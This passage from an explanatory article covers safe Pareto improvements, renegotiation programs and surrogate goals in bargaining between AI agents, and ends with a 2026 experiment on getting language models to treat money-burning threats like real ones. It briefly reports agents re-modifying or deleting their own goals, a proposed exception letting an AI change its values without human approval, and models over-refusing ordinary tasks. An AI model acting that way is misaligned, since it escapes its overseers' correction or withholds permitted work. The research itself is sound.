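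In their main example, melting ice opens a sea passage between two countries. Each can assert its claim by announcing it or by sending its navy. If only one sends its navy, it wins the disputed waters, and if both do, they go to war. Each country could also claim the other's waters, but these more aggressive strategies are strictly dominated, so nobody expects either country to use them.

Suppose each country expects to get its way, which is worth 5. No single deal can satisfy both, because their payoffs add up to at most 7. But they can agree to play a "token game" first. Each secretly writes "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. They have promised in advance what they will do for each combination, using a public lottery where necessary. These promises turn every original payoff v into 0.6v + 2.

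| What the countries choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| The first sends its navy, the second announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

They can reach these payoffs with outcomes that would never occur in normal play. If both countries claim the whole passage and only the first uses its navy, the first gets 8 and the second gets −1. A lottery that picks this outcome two thirds of the time and its mirror image one third of the time is worth 5 to the first country and 2 to the second. If both papers read "navy", the countries hold an even lottery between war and joint control, which is worth −4 to each.

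The token game doesn't give either country a reason to become more aggressive. In both games, a country is indifferent between its two choices if it thinks the other will announce 10 times in 13. War does less harm on average in the token game, but yielding also gives a higher payoff.

This method fails if two different outcomes of normal play are already on the Pareto frontier, because their payoffs have to stay the same. Each player's new payoffs must also be a straight-line function of their old ones, and if such a function leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves them all unchanged. In the earlier game of Chicken, both outcomes in which one driver swerves are on the frontier, so the drivers can't use a token game of this kind to make the crash less harmful.

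Players can also promise to disarm by giving up certain actions. Deciding whether any disarmament would be a safe improvement is NP-complete, whereas a computer can search quickly for token games that use lotteries. If all the players can prove what they would have done by default, they can instead promise to replace any inefficient result with a better one. Such an improvement exists whenever normal play could end inefficiently, as it could in Chicken.

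Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, also allow the players to use money. One of their schemes, for the game of Chicken, requires an outsider who is willing to bet. A crash gives each driver −9, and every other outcome gives the two of them a total of 6. Before playing, the drivers sell a ticket to the outsider and share the proceeds. They then write down their choices. If both have written "go straight", they play one of the other outcomes instead and pay the ticket holder 24, split so that each driver ends up with −9 before counting the ticket proceeds. If each driver goes straight one time in six, the ticket is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. When both choose to go straight, they still lose as much as in a crash, but the money goes to the ticket holder instead of being destroyed, and the drivers have already been paid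 for the ticket.

The scheme works only if selling the ticket doesn't change how the drivers play. They must not commit to strategies before the sale, because committing to reckless ones would raise the ticket's price. The buyer must have no influence over the drivers. The price must also stay secret until they have played, because they could infer from it how likely the buyer thinks a clash is.

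To see how often safe improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments produced larger improvements than earlier methods, and produced them far more often. But payments tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use, because they can divide the same gain in many ways.

### Renegotiation

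DiGiovanni and his co-authors rely on being able to verify what each side would have done. A renegotiation program contains a default program, which bargains as the agent would have bargained anyway. When it meets another renegotiation program, it computes the outcome if both used their defaults. If that outcome is inefficient and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

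In their example, two assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first principal gets 3 from slot 1 and 1 from slot 2, the second gets the reverse, and both get 1 from slot 3. If the assistants insist on different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. The assistants could agree to meet in slot 3 whenever this would happen.

However, the assistants may then disagree about which improvement to make. If the first will replace a failed negotiation only with slot 1 and the second only with slot 2, the negotiation still fails. To avoid this, each can name a set of acceptable results, and both programs then pick an efficient one from the overlap.

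With such sets, the guarantee that DiGiovanni and colleagues proved gives each principal at least 1, the payoff of their least favourite outcome on the Pareto frontier, so nobody does worse than if they had conceded completely.

The proof depends on which results an agent adds to its set. If the first assistant expects no meeting, it can add results in which the second principal gets exactly 1 and the first principal gets at least 1. The second assistant could have secured 1 for its principal by giving in, so the offer gives it no reason to hold out for more. If the first assistant also offered results worth 2 to the second principal, the second assistant might drop slot 1 from its own set in the hope of getting one of them.

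An agent's set also has to depend on the other agent's program. Adding slot 3 unconditionally would help against someone who would otherwise refuse every compromise, but could lead to a worse result against someone willing to accept slot 1. The guarantee can't be raised, because in any game where the players' interests conflict, there are beliefs under which they do no better than this minimum, even if they renegotiate repeatedly.

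### Demanding more when conflict is cheap

All these schemes make conflict less harmful, which may tempt people to bargain harder. A critic of safe Pareto improvements illustrated this with bandits who ambush a caravan. If the caravan gives in, some of the goods get trampled and each side gets a payoff of 3. If it resists, each gets −2. Under a safe improvement, the bandits come unarmed, and the caravan responds as it would have to armed bandits. If it gives in, nothing gets trampled and each side gets 4. If it resists, it keeps its goods and gets 9, while the bandits get −1.

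Both sides gain as long as the caravan's behaviour stays the same. But the merchant chooses the caravan's orders. When the bandits were armed, ordering it to resist would have left the merchant 5 worse off than giving in. Now that they come unarmed, it leaves the merchant 5 better off. If merchants therefore order their caravans to resist, the bandits lose by coming unarmed and will go back to carrying weapons. Similarly, once Alice is threatening only to burn money, Bob would like his agent to refuse every time, but if she learned that it did, she would return to the advertisements.

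The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda compares this problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It proposes that an agent should expect others to join a safe improvement only if joining doesn't encourage higher demands. The agenda considers two versions of this condition. In the weaker version, an agent's demands mustn't depend on whether the other side takes part. In the stronger version, they mustn't depend on whether the agent expects the other side to take part. The merchant could meet the weaker condition by giving the caravan the same orders for armed and unarmed bandits, but would fail the stronger one if those orders were harsher because the merchant expected the bandits to come unarmed.

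If others insist on the stronger condition, it matters when the agent adopts its surrogate goal. An agent that already cares about the surrogate stands to lose if negotiation fails, so it has a reason to moderate its demands. If Bob fixes the demands first and adds the surrogate afterwards, he sets them knowing that he will lose nothing if negotiation fails. The agenda therefore suggests that surrogate goals may work only if the agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. This seems like a good reason to adopt them early, but Alice would still need to be able to check that Bob did. The agenda leaves open which condition others would insist on.

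### The justification gap

Oesterheld also points out a gap in the theoretical justification for safe Pareto improvements. The theory compares an improvement with what would happen if all the principals told their representatives to play the true game. It doesn't show that a principal should prefer the improvement to every other available instruction.

For example, suppose the countries in the dispute over the sea passage choose at random, each announcing 10 times in 13. The original game is then worth about 1.5 to each country, and the token game about 2.9. But one country might believe it could get 5 by sending a representative who enjoys war, because the other would back down. The proof that 2.9 is better than 1.5 gives that country no reason to join. If both countries think this way, they may end up at war even though a safe improvement was available.

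One way to close the gap is to find a transformation that improves on any original policies, including warlike ones. Renegotiation attempts this by letting an agent use any program as its default. A country that planned to send its warlike representative could still do so and renegotiate only if a war would result. But instead of the assumption about instructions, renegotiation relies on the earlier assumption about beliefs, that others won't bargain harder against an agent willing to renegotiate. Agents' beliefs about each other before they commit were the main problem for fair policies too. Renegotiation also requires each side to be able to verify what the other's default would have done.

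Nevertheless, according to the agenda, one advantage of safe improvements is that agents who disagree about fairness can use them. In the dispute over the sea passage, the countries can adopt the token game without settling who deserves the waters. But they have to choose between different safe improvements, and may disagree about which one to use.

### Threateners who don't cooperate

A surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice believes in it and chooses to threaten it. If she doesn't believe that his agent cares about burned money, she will threaten the advertisements, and the agent will respond as it would have without the surrogate, so Bob is no worse off than before. If Bob announced a surrogate goal without giving his agent one, and Alice realized this, she would also threaten the advertisements.

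Baumann notes that an agent with a surrogate goal has an incentive to hide it, because people who hear about the goal may threaten it. It is therefore easier to announce the goal before adopting it. With AI systems, developers could build the goal in from the start, and threateners might be able to check it by running an accurate simulation of the agent.

A modified agent may also want to modify itself again, which is why Yudkowsky rejected his version of the idea. An agent that really hates platinum spheres has as much reason to protect itself from threats about spheres as it once had to protect itself from death threats, so it may adopt a second surrogate or try to delete the first. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to making no further changes. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its values, because it could follow a policy of taking threats against the surrogate seriously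 if that policy looked best in advance.

A threatener may ignore the surrogate goal even if she believes the agent has it. If the agent responds the same way to both threats and they cost the same to make, Alice has no reason to prefer threatening to burn money. She might also make both threats at once to increase the pressure. Bob could have his agent give in to the advertisement threat less often, say 50 percent of the time instead of 60. This reduces Alice's average gain from that threat from $50 to $25, so she would do better to threaten to burn money. But if she doesn't understand surrogate goals and makes the advertisement threat anyway, Bob's average loss rises from $520 to $600.

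The 2026 agenda describes a gentler method. The agent could respond to a threat to burn $95 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. Alice would then make $52 on average by switching, and Bob wouldn't have to become any tougher. But threats would become slightly more profitable, so he may face more of them or slightly higher demands. Neither method works on someone who wants to hurt Bob for its own sake.

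### Keeping the option open

If safe improvements benefit everyone, advanced AI systems may discover and use them without help. DiGiovanni, who leads the Center's work on the subject, thinks they probably will, but worries that they or their developers might first do something that rules this out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult a human.

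According to its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), the Center on Long-Term Risk published the agenda in April and has since begun testing whether current models are willing to make commitments that would unwisely rule out safe improvements, but a staff shortage is holding back the work. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes how such tests might work and which behaviours would count as clear mistakes.

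### An experiment with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues published what they believe to be the first experimental work on surrogate goals. They tried to make language models respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats. They used 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead.

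They compared four methods:

- **A prompt** explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model on examples of the desired responses.
- **The three-step method** has the model first decide whether the text contains a surrogate threat, then rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally respond to the rewritten text. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
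- **A variant of the three-step method** uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

In the three-step method, the model that makes the final decision never sees the surrogate threat, so it must respond as it would to an ordinary threat if the first two steps work perfectly. A model that saw both threats might reason that burning money does the user no harm, and refuse.

The models needed careful instructions before the test could work. Some never gave in to threats, which would have made matching the responses trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, perhaps because people in their training data rarely make a threat unless the other person minds the consequences. The researchers therefore told the models that giving in is sometimes rational and that they should ignore threats that wouldn't hurt the user.

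They then usually sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They scored each method by the average squared difference between the two probabilities, so a score of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning produced the closest match, the three-step method came a close second, and the prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, but the prompt did not.

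The methods ranked differently on side effects. A model with this surrogate goal shouldn't start protecting banknotes from accidental fires, for example. The researchers wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat and measured how much each method changed the models' choices.

| Method | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | At most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model |
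| Prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

The three-step method and fine-tuning had little or no effect on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores didn't fall, but the prompt made it refuse far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. The researchers favour the three-step method because it gives a close match with the fewest side effects.

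These results come from old models. The researchers used the November 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024. They fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, in April 2024. That model also refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method gave results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models would probably follow the prompt better, so the prompt may no longer perform as poorly.

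The experiment tests whether an agent can behave as if it had a surrogate goal, but not whether the goal would protect anyone. The scenarios fixed the threats in advance, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe the surrogate goal was real or whether to threaten it. The models also had only two options, giving in or refusing. In a real dispute, Bob's agent might answer the threat of hostile advertisements by preparing its own campaign, but it isn't clear how it could respond similarly to a threat to burn money.
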